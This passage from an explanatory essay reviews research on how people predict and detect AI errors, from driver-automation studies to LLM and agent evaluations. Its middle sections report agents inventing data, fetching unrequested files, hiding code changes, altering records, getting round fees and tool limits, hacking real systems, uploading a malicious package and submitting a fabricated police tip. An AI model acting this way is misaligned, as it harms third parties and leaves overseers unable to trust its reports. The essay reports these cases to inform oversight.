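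Of the 76 drivers in the relevant comparison, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. They crashed even though reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limitations and their own responsibility to supervise it. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they must act, and that looking at the road with both hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee that they will.

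A supervisor can therefore notice a hazard without noticing the system's error. The driver sees a stopped car, but it is a problem only if the automation won't brake, and the automation has handled everything for the past half hour. Waiting to find out uses up the time available to respond. In the Iowa simulator, a car travelling at 70 mph towards one doing 30 would get about 18 metres closer every second the driver waited.

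Some of the drivers may have had other reasons not to react. A person might choose to run over a garbage bag, and people on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt. Even so, a later analysis of the same 76 drivers found that some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and that only drivers with high trust in the car crashed. The finding about trust conflicts with that of a much smaller study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. The smaller study may have missed the effect of trust, or trust may matter more after the car has driven faultlessly for a long time.

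The crashes on the test track show that drivers can know a system's limits in general and still not expect a failure when it happens. More drivers might have crashed without instruction, though, so the crashes don't prove that it is useless. The strong group in Iowa had studied particular situations in which adaptive cruise control might fail, and drove soon afterwards. They also faced several staged events in one drive, so a failure would have seemed less surprising than after 30 uneventful minutes.

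Experiencing a system's failures may prepare drivers better than experiencing its successes. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* describes a later AAA Foundation study in which drivers who met rare failures of adaptive cruise control, as well as routine events, understood it better than those who met only routine events. Drivers rarely get this experience in ordinary driving, because the more reliable a system is, the fewer failures they see.

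## Language models and agents: the errors they make and how often reviewers notice

Someone checking a language model's answer usually has more time than a driver approaching a stopped car, but the answers can be about anything from arithmetic to prescriptions, so nobody can study the model's failures on every subject in advance. An obvious shortcut is to trust the model on questions that look easy and check the rest.

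In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether the way models err makes this shortcut safe. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models and the open research project BLOOM. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and did small office tasks, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers in total.

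The researchers asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, then looked for features that correlated with those expectations, such as the number of carried digits in a sum. They scored every question from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

For nearly every model and subject, accuracy fell as questions became harder for humans. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of those right. GPT-4 came closest to having an error-free range of difficulty, with almost perfect answers to science questions of up to medium difficulty. It improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

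How difficult humans find a question can predict a model's errors well, even when no level of difficulty is safe to leave unchecked. One model might answer every question below 50 on the difficulty scale correctly and every question above it wrongly, while another's accuracy might fall gradually from 80% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest. Both show difficulty alignment, but a supervisor can skip the easy questions only with the first. Zhou and colleagues scored models on how close they came to this sudden drop in accuracy. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw versions, but further from a sudden drop.

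### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoided questions. The early GPT-3 models often avoided answering. GPT-4 almost never did, and wrong answers had replaced much of the avoidance. A supervisor loses a useful warning when a model stops declining questions it can't answer.

Much of the older models' avoidance, though, was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which warned the reader only because it was obviously useless. Later models more often explained that they didn't know, but not often enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance. They also seldom declined much more often as the questions got harder.

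In a separate study, the researchers showed people the models' outputs and asked whether each one was correct, was incorrect or avoided the question. Participants could also say they were unsure. The researchers recruited them through an online service, and most were not experts in the subjects. The paper plots how often participants took a wrong answer for a right one but does not state the percentages. This mistake was rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

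Both are simple to check. Anyone can see that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq", even if they couldn't have found the word. But checking which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, takes a map and population figures. An answer that was easy to check helped reviewers notice errors more than an easy question did.

Participants could recognise hard questions but were no more likely to reject the answers to them. Suppose a reviewer rejects 20% of answers at every level of difficulty. If 10% of easy answers and 60% of hard answers are wrong, the reviewer could catch all the errors on easy questions but at most a third of those on hard ones.

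The models in this study are now old, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use outside tools. A model with a calculator has little trouble with long additions. But even the best models on *Humanity's First Exam* got some easy questions wrong. Some models now express doubt in a sizeable minority of their wrong answers, so the loss of warnings has partly reversed, more at some companies than at others.

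Newer models can also pass a standard test and fail a slightly altered one. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, describes this pattern in puzzles about what another person believes. Early models mostly failed these puzzles. Later ones, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, solve many of the standard versions but still fail easily when the puzzles change slightly. A reviewer who has seen a model solve the standard version may therefore trust it too much on a variant.

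### Agents and people on the same tasks

An agent takes many steps before anyone sees the result, such as searching the web, opening files, and writing and running a program. A mistake at any step can affect everything that follows. The reviewer has to decide whether to check only the finished work or also how the agent produced it.

Song and colleagues report that when information changes, models have much more trouble than people recalling the latest version, because earlier versions interfere. This weakness could matter more over many steps. An agent that read an old price list and then a new one might go back to the old prices. A person might do that too, but a reviewer would probably not expect it from a worker who had just read the new list. Their survey covers reasoning tests, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake at work.

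*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks, including checking attendance records, modelling share prices and designing a company logo. Three freelancers did each task (48 freelancers in all), using whatever software they liked. The researchers selected them for relevant qualifications and good ratings from earlier clients. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

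The researchers recorded every mouse click and keystroke, along with screenshots, and used a language model to group them into larger steps, such as "apply formatting to data sheet", so that they could match the steps of a person and an agent on the same task. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual work such as design, which people did by eye on the screen. A designer moving a logo can see when it overlaps the text, but an agent that writes code for the same page may never look at the result. Wang and colleagues list poor vision among the causes of the agents' failures, along with misunderstanding what the client wanted and trouble converting files between formats.

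The most worrying errors were harder to see. Some agents invented data to produce a plausible result. Others could not read a file the user had supplied and fetched a different one without being asked. People sometimes invent figures too, but a freelancer who can't open a client's spreadsheet would normally ask for another copy. A reviewer used to such freelancers may take a complete table as evidence that the worker could read the data.

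The agents took 88% to 97% less time than the screened professionals they were compared with and cost 90% to 96% less, but their work was worse. The agents were 2025 systems running on models that are now well behind the best, so failure rates have probably changed a lot since then. But when an agent fills a gap instead of reporting it, the reviewer still loses the warning that the gap would have provided.

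### Going round a restriction

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a related problem on real websites. The company grouped the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a token or fee that restricted access to data
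- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-reading tool

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail involved ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

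Office workers also sometimes find ways around blocked websites, and plenty of people have read an article without paying for it. A manager could easily foresee that an agent told to collect data might try to avoid a fee. But most office workers would not know how to run commands on somebody else's server, and those who did would generally recognise that they were breaking in. A supervisor who pictures an ordinary employee would therefore probably not think to forbid an agent from running such commands.

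In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a tip that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of the killer. The Philadelphia police said the tip was flagged as spam and never passed on for investigation.

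A person testing web forms might well submit one by mistake, but would more likely type "test" than a plausible account of a sighting. Almost no competent worker would invent evidence about a real murder to complete an exercise, so few humans would make this error. The written instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them anticipated several ways to cause harm on a random website, but apparently did not anticipate false evidence being submitted through a form.

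According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits on the task might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that it also relies on training and automatic filters, because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Human employees fill many gaps in their instructions with common sense, so nobody writes down that they must not mislead the police. Supervisors engage in human projection when they rely on an agent to fill the same gaps.

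Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software.

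Like Claude, a human security tester might trust the briefing for a while and explain away signs that it was wrong. But a tester would have strong reasons, including the risk of prosecution, to stop and ask before uploading malicious software to what might be the real PyPI. These incidents resemble human errors more in the reasoning that led to them than in how far the model went.

Anthropic has separately published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. It wants developers to use such cases to measure similar failures elsewhere. The table combines some of these cases with the errors above and adds what a reviewer would probably see in the finished work.

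| What the agent did | Described by | What the finished work might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Invented missing data | Wang and colleagues | A complete and plausible table |
| Used a different file from the one supplied | Wang and colleagues | A finished analysis of the wrong material |
| Got round a fee or token to reach data | Anthropic | The data that the user asked for |
| Hid a code change | Anthropic | A program that seems to work |
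| Altered records | Anthropic | Consistent records, unless someone kept the originals |

In all five cases, a reviewer could learn more from a record of the agent's actions than from the finished work. A reviewer who sees only the result might even be more satisfied than if the agent had stopped, because stopping would have left the task undone.

### Errors that change from run to run

Even a reviewer who knows the kinds of mistakes an agent makes may be unable to say whether it will make one this time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error varies between attempts at the same task. They used a standard division from statistics:

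error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same on average, such as always choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the tasks:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

On a task that an agent either passes or fails, a pass can be scored as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that fails with probability p then has an average score of 1 − p, which is p short of the target, so its bias² is p². Its variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. An agent that fails 30% of the time has a bias² of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so its error-incoherence on that task, which is the variance as a share of the total, is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%. An agent that always fails has no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero.

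The next table applies this to three imaginary agents. Each attempts the same ten tasks and fails three on average. Each agent's supervisor knows its failure rate on every task but has time to review only three tasks.

| How the agent fails | Total bias² | Total variance | Error-incoherence | Failures among the three best tasks to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same three tasks | 3.0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
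| Fails six tasks half of the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Fails all ten tasks 30% of the time | 0.9 | 2.1 | 70% | 30% |

All three agents have an accuracy of 70%. If an agent always fails the same three of its ten tasks, its supervisor can find every error by reviewing those three. If it fails all ten tasks equally often, its record doesn't help the supervisor choose which tasks to review, and reviewing any three finds only 30% of the failures.

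There is a similar limit on predicting a single run. If a task fails at random 30% of the time, the best forecast is 30%, however well the supervisor knows the agent. To see this, let q be the supervisor's forecast of failure and score it by the squared difference from what happens. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, where it equals p(1 − p), the same as the variance. With a 30% failure rate, always predicting success gives a penalty of 0.30, and a perfect understanding of the agent lowers it only to 0.21.

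"At random" here means unpredictable from what the supervisor knows beforehand. If the agent fails whenever a website loads slowly, someone who can see the connection speed could predict its failures better. The supervisor can also check the work once the agent has finished, and so may detect errors they couldn't predict.

Errors of this kind are in one way easier to expose, because a second attempt may give a different answer. For tasks that an agent passes or fails, error-incoherence is the share of failures that an independent second attempt would get right. The agent that fails every task 30% of the time would succeed on 70% of its failed tasks the second time, though the reviewer would still have to work out which attempt was right. The agent that always fails the same three tasks would fail them again, and two matching answers could falsely reassure a reviewer.

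### How reasoning and action affect the variation

Hägele and colleagues ran at least 30 attempts per question in most of their experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, multiple-choice questions about safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software and automated tests check the fix.

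Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be partly because models reason longer about harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer attempts still had much higher error-incoherence on both the science questions and SWE-bench.

Longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, so a reviewer could not use an unusually long run to tell that an answer was wrong. Length mainly indicated that another attempt might have a different result. Unlike longer reasoning that a model did on its own, higher reasoning settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of the models except Sonnet 4.

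Increasing model size did not reliably reduce error-incoherence. Among the Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones, although the larger models made fewer errors overall. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

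Averaging several attempts worked better. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is much less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because an agent that has sent a false tip to the police, for example, can't take it back by trying again.

### How far the "hot mess" finding goes

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, supervisors could foresee fewer failures from an agent's record. There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this conclusion to current agents.

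An agent's error-incoherence can rise even when the agent improves a lot. Suppose an agent used to fail ten tasks every time and now fails each of them 20% of the time. Its expected failures have dropped from ten to two, but its error-incoherence has risen from zero to 80%. Its supervisor has fewer errors to catch, though each one is harder to predict. Error-incoherence is therefore useful only alongside the total error.

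Some of the measured variation may also have come from the prompts, because each attempt at the science and general-knowledge questions included a different set of worked examples. A model that was highly sensitive to certain examples would have looked inconsistent, though someone who understood that sensitivity could have predicted some of its errors.

The tasks all had clear goals, and the researchers don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing for these tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The persistence described in Anthropic's October report looks more like this kind of bias, because models repeatedly leaned towards finishing the task. A supervisor could learn to expect workarounds wherever a task runs into a restriction, even without knowing what form they will take.

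A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows that a model can repeat an error without making it in every run. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were otherwise alike, the best estimate of the chance of such actions in another run would be about 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Someone who had watched five runs chosen at random would have had about a three in ten chance of seeing no such action.

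The newest models in the hot mess study date from 2025. Newer models still made both consistent and occasional errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, but its questions are too short to show what happens when a 2026 agent works for several hours.

### What reviewers find

An agent's reviewer often has far too much material to read. Anthropic found the first three of its hacking incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer, the company found that set and a fourth incident in it, which had happened in January.

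The first search therefore found three of the four serious incidents now known. This 75% is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate, because four incidents are very few and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. The searchers missed the fourth incident because they had left out the transcripts that contained it, so better recognition of bad behaviour would not have helped.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. Using Claude made the search possible, but a model reviewing transcripts from related models may overlook the same things they did. For example, if Claude tends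 to misread evidence that a system is real, it could also do so as a reviewer.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip sent to them "unacceptable". Their spam filter had stopped the tip in the meantime. The filter worked without anyone having to predict how Claude fails, but it might not stop a more convincing message.

A reviewer who can read all of a single piece of work may still misjudge it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that counting how often reviewers reject flawed work isn't enough, because they may reject it for the wrong reason. Someone who marks answers right or wrong by tossing a coin will reject about half of the flawed ones without finding a single flaw. Similarly, a code reviewer might send a program back over a harmless line and miss the real fault.

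To allow a stricter test, Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked the errors in the flawed ones. The researchers then asked leading models of the time to find the errors, and human experts still did better than the best model on some of the material. But models had been told to insert some of the errors, and experts had rewritten some of those insertions, so an expert's success at finding them may not carry over to the errors an agent makes on its own.

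AI criticism can help people find more flaws. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's criticisms of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. They could still have missed most of the flaws, since going from two in ten to three is a 50% increase. The summaries were also much easier to check than a large program or a long record of an agent's actions.

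Checking also takes time. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, workers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process were 24% more efficient, while those who handed work over to it were 18% slower, mostly because they had to verify and debug its output. The workers chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the tasks they did. For a worker under pressure to keep the time that agents save, checking is the obvious thing to cut, and the invented data would then be among the errors most likely to get through.

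## How well people predict where an AI will fail

Few supervisors have a record of an AI system's failures, so many expect it to fail where a person would, a habit called human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) defined this habit precisely and tested it in *Human Learning about AI*.

The ability model is an account of how people ordinarily judge one another. In this model, each person has a general level of ability in a subject, and each task has a level of difficulty. More able people succeed more often, and everyone succeeds less often on harder tasks. Observers who think this way will draw strong conclusions from surprising results, taking failure on an easy task as a sign of low general ability and success on a hard one as a sign of high general ability.

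Suppose half the students in a maths class are strong and half are weak. Strong students answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while weak students answer 80% and 15% correctly. An observer who sees one answer from an unknown student can work out how likely that student is to be strong.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 9% |
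| Fails a hard question | 32% |
| Solves an easy question | 55% |
| Solves a hard question | 80% |

These inferences are sound for the students. Projection happens when the observer applies them to an AI and keeps the human scale of difficulty:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If an AI fails easy and hard questions equally often, failing an easy one is no more informative about its ability than failing a hard one, but an observer with a high λ will still treat it as strong evidence against the AI.

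### Predicting a maths test

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. In August 2023 they gave all the questions to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right. They later measured how hard each question was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT had missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

They also asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each question themselves before predicting, so they had some sense of how hard it was.

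| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

People trusted ChatGPT too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. A supervisor who did the same would check its answers to hard questions and skip its answers to easy ones, though both were equally likely to be wrong.

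Predictions for ChatGPT fell only about half as steeply as those for a person. The most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person's results also gave estimates that fell about this gently. Some of the difference may therefore come from a belief that machines are good at maths, rather than from people only partly applying their expectations of humans to ChatGPT.

The researchers also tested how people learn from a single result. Participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on a hard question, saw how it had done on a second question, and then predicted again. A success raised their expectations more if the second question was harder for people, by about 1.6 extra percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty. A failure lowered their expectations more if the second question was easier for people, but this effect was only about half as large.

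One possible reason is that participants were always predicting how the AI would do on a hard question. A failure on another hard question may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one, which would partly offset how much worse the easy failure looks. The experiment gives better evidence that people overrate an AI after an impressive success than that they dismiss it after a silly mistake.

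### Sixty rounds of feedback

Projection would matter less if people quickly learned to stop doing it. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI. After each choice, they saw whether the answer was right. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level, and each was labelled with its level.

| | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
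|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 78% | 66% |
| High-school problems | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give the AI only the high-school problems. Someone who projects completely can't settle on this policy because, under the ability model, an AI that beats people on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones. They will end up giving the AI either all of the problems or none.

Some participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw the same success rates from an anonymous "black box". At the end, all participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Among Morgan's users, 34% assigned it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black box's users. Fewer of Morgan's users chose the best policy (55%, compared with 73% for the black box).

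The groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 showed the same drop in over-adoption, but participants did not make the best choice more often, apparently because many misjudged which problems were harder for people. The researchers added the school-level labels for the second sample. The black-box presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

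Over-adoption also lowered scores only a little and was an easy mistake to make. On the final 20 problems, the best policy would produce 14.4 right answers on average, and giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2. A participant who had split the 30 grade-school problems evenly between the AI and the person had about a three in ten chance of seeing the AI do at least as well, by luck alone. Even so, more than half of Morgan's users found the best policy. They had immediate feedback and problems already sorted into the two groups that mattered, and few supervisors have either.

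### Mistakes no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. It compares each question with prepared ones and shows the answer to the closest match. People have vetted all the answers, so when the chatbot fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where to install the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

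The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents rated the two answers about equally useless. But the parents thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one misunderstanding than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were either the more or the less human-like ones from their pairs.

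Parents' trust in the chatbot fell 75% more after the less human-like mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen those mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Because so few people did, the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

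Most of the chatbot's answers are useful, and a bizarre mistake is weak evidence against this. A bizarre mistake may also do less harm than a plausible one because it is easier to notice. A parent will see at once that an answer is about baby food, but the researchers had to warn their raters that some useless answers looked useful at a glance. Easily caught errors may therefore reduce people's trust the most.

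Projection gives someone who knows little about an AI a starting point, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't say that it is always a mistake. Learning about each kind of task separately would be more accurate but slower. How well projection works depends on the AI's difficulty alignment. It would have predicted the fracture-detection program's errors on X-rays and GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in the Dutch word game fairly well, but it would have been a bad guide to which tasks models fail on *Humanity's First Exam*.

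### From one answer to another

Besides difficulty, people consider how closely questions are related. A good answer in physics may raise their expectations for maths but not for Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how someone's belief that a model will get one question right changes after seeing its answer to another.

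In one study, researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people revise their predictions about an AI after seeing one of its answers. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where it would. The model predicted these changes fairly well, so people must generalise in somewhat regular ways. It also predicted that people would change their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

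People can generalise in consistent ways and still misjudge what a model can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus, which deals with several changing quantities at once, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Students learn single-variable calculus first, so a user who tries both models may reasonably conclude that A can do arithmetic and B can do all of maths. The table shows what happens if there are 100 questions of each kind.

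| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 arithmetic | 100 arithmetic, 100 single-variable, 100 multivariable |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% |

Model B can answer everything that A can and more, but it is less accurate on the work its user gives it. B adds 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so switching to B leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the user also checks some of the work, the single-variable questions will probably be among the last they check.

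Vafa and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight real models. They used their trained model to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the models' actual results. GPT-4 scored best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model and worst when they needed 99%, where wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones.

However, the scores at that strict setting were very close, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. They mostly measure how much people would doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people would, on average, have given the model about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. GPT-4's last place may be mostly noise, but people would have given each of the eight models a better than even chance of being right on the questions it failed.

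Some of these failures had little to do with difficulty. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out who was playing which position after two footballers swapped places but failed an almost identical puzzle, so comparing the difficulty of the two puzzles would not have predicted the failure.

### Learning what an AI is good at

In both of these studies, the AI could do one thing well and a related thing badly. To learn this, a supervisor has to judge each ability separately. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a trivia experiment with 203 participants to test whether people do this. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities or maths. After every set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI and human partners with similar scores on each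 topic, and two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each estimate.

Without this feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then mostly levelled off without reaching the true scores.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences. They expected its scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the actual scores did so to about the same degree. For example, after one round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for maths and video games were already too low. A supervisor who does this will respond to an error in one kind of work by checking everything a little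 more, when it would be better to check that kind of work a lot more.

People only partly project their own sense of difficulty onto an AI. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they expected other people to have done badly too, but they hardly lowered their expectations of the AI. They seem to have thought of the AI as a generally clever machine, less likely than another person to struggle with what they themselves found hard.

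Feedback on each case might teach people more than a total score. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which people watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. A simulated assistant gave recommendations that were right 75% of the time. Its three versions made different kinds of mistake in each set of 40 videos.

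| Version | Stalled vessels it called flowing | Flowing vessels it called stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Misses stalls | 9 | 1 |
| Raises false alarms | 1 | 9 |

The volunteers saw 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the right answer after each one, then judged another 40 without being told the answers. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know, or weren't sure, what kinds of errors the assistant made. Two versions of the assistant made more of one kind of error than the other. Of the 33 volunteers who had used one of these versions and answered the question, only nine correctly named the more common kind, while 21 thought the errors were evenly divided.

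Knowing the pattern would have been useful, because nine of the false-alarm version's 28 reports of a stall were wrong, compared with only one of its 12 reports of flowing blood. But ten errors in 40 videos gave the volunteers little to learn from, and they were busy judging the videos and hadn't been told to look for a pattern.

Participants still caught errors that they couldn't describe. Working alone, they had been better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. They rejected about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations from the false-alarm version, whose errors were nearly all on flowing vessels, and about half of those from the version that missed stalls. Their own skill at the task seems to have protected them even without an accurate mental model of the assistant. Inkpen and colleagues add that an accurate mental model may not be enough, since someone who knows when to distrust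 the assistant still has to find the right answer.

### Errors on easy tasks and the willingness to rely on AI

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether seeing an AI fail at easy tasks makes people less willing to use it, and did not find a clear effect. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. They arranged for the tool to fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

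Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid what the chance is worth, so a bid shows how much someone would rely on the tool when money is at stake.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids differed little between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) and errors on hard ones ($0.25), and the gap could easily be due to chance. An effect of two or three cents is still possible, though, and two extra errors lowered bids by about that much.

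Other results showed signs of the expected effect. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general opinion of how useful AI is more than errors on hard ones did, as measured by a questionnaire before and after the task. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams also bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones. That difference came from an unplanned follow-up analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

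These results conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux asked what people expected on particular questions, while the main comparison here averages each group's bids across easy and hard diagrams. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams could bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and have the same average as someone who learned the opposite. So we can't tell from the average whether people knew where the tool would fail, only how much they relied on it.

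Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator is very unlike a person because it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people know this and rely on it without hesitation. A tool that matches expectations becomes clear after a few examples, but one that doesn't can also become clear if the user has enough experience with it or its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is easy to spot.

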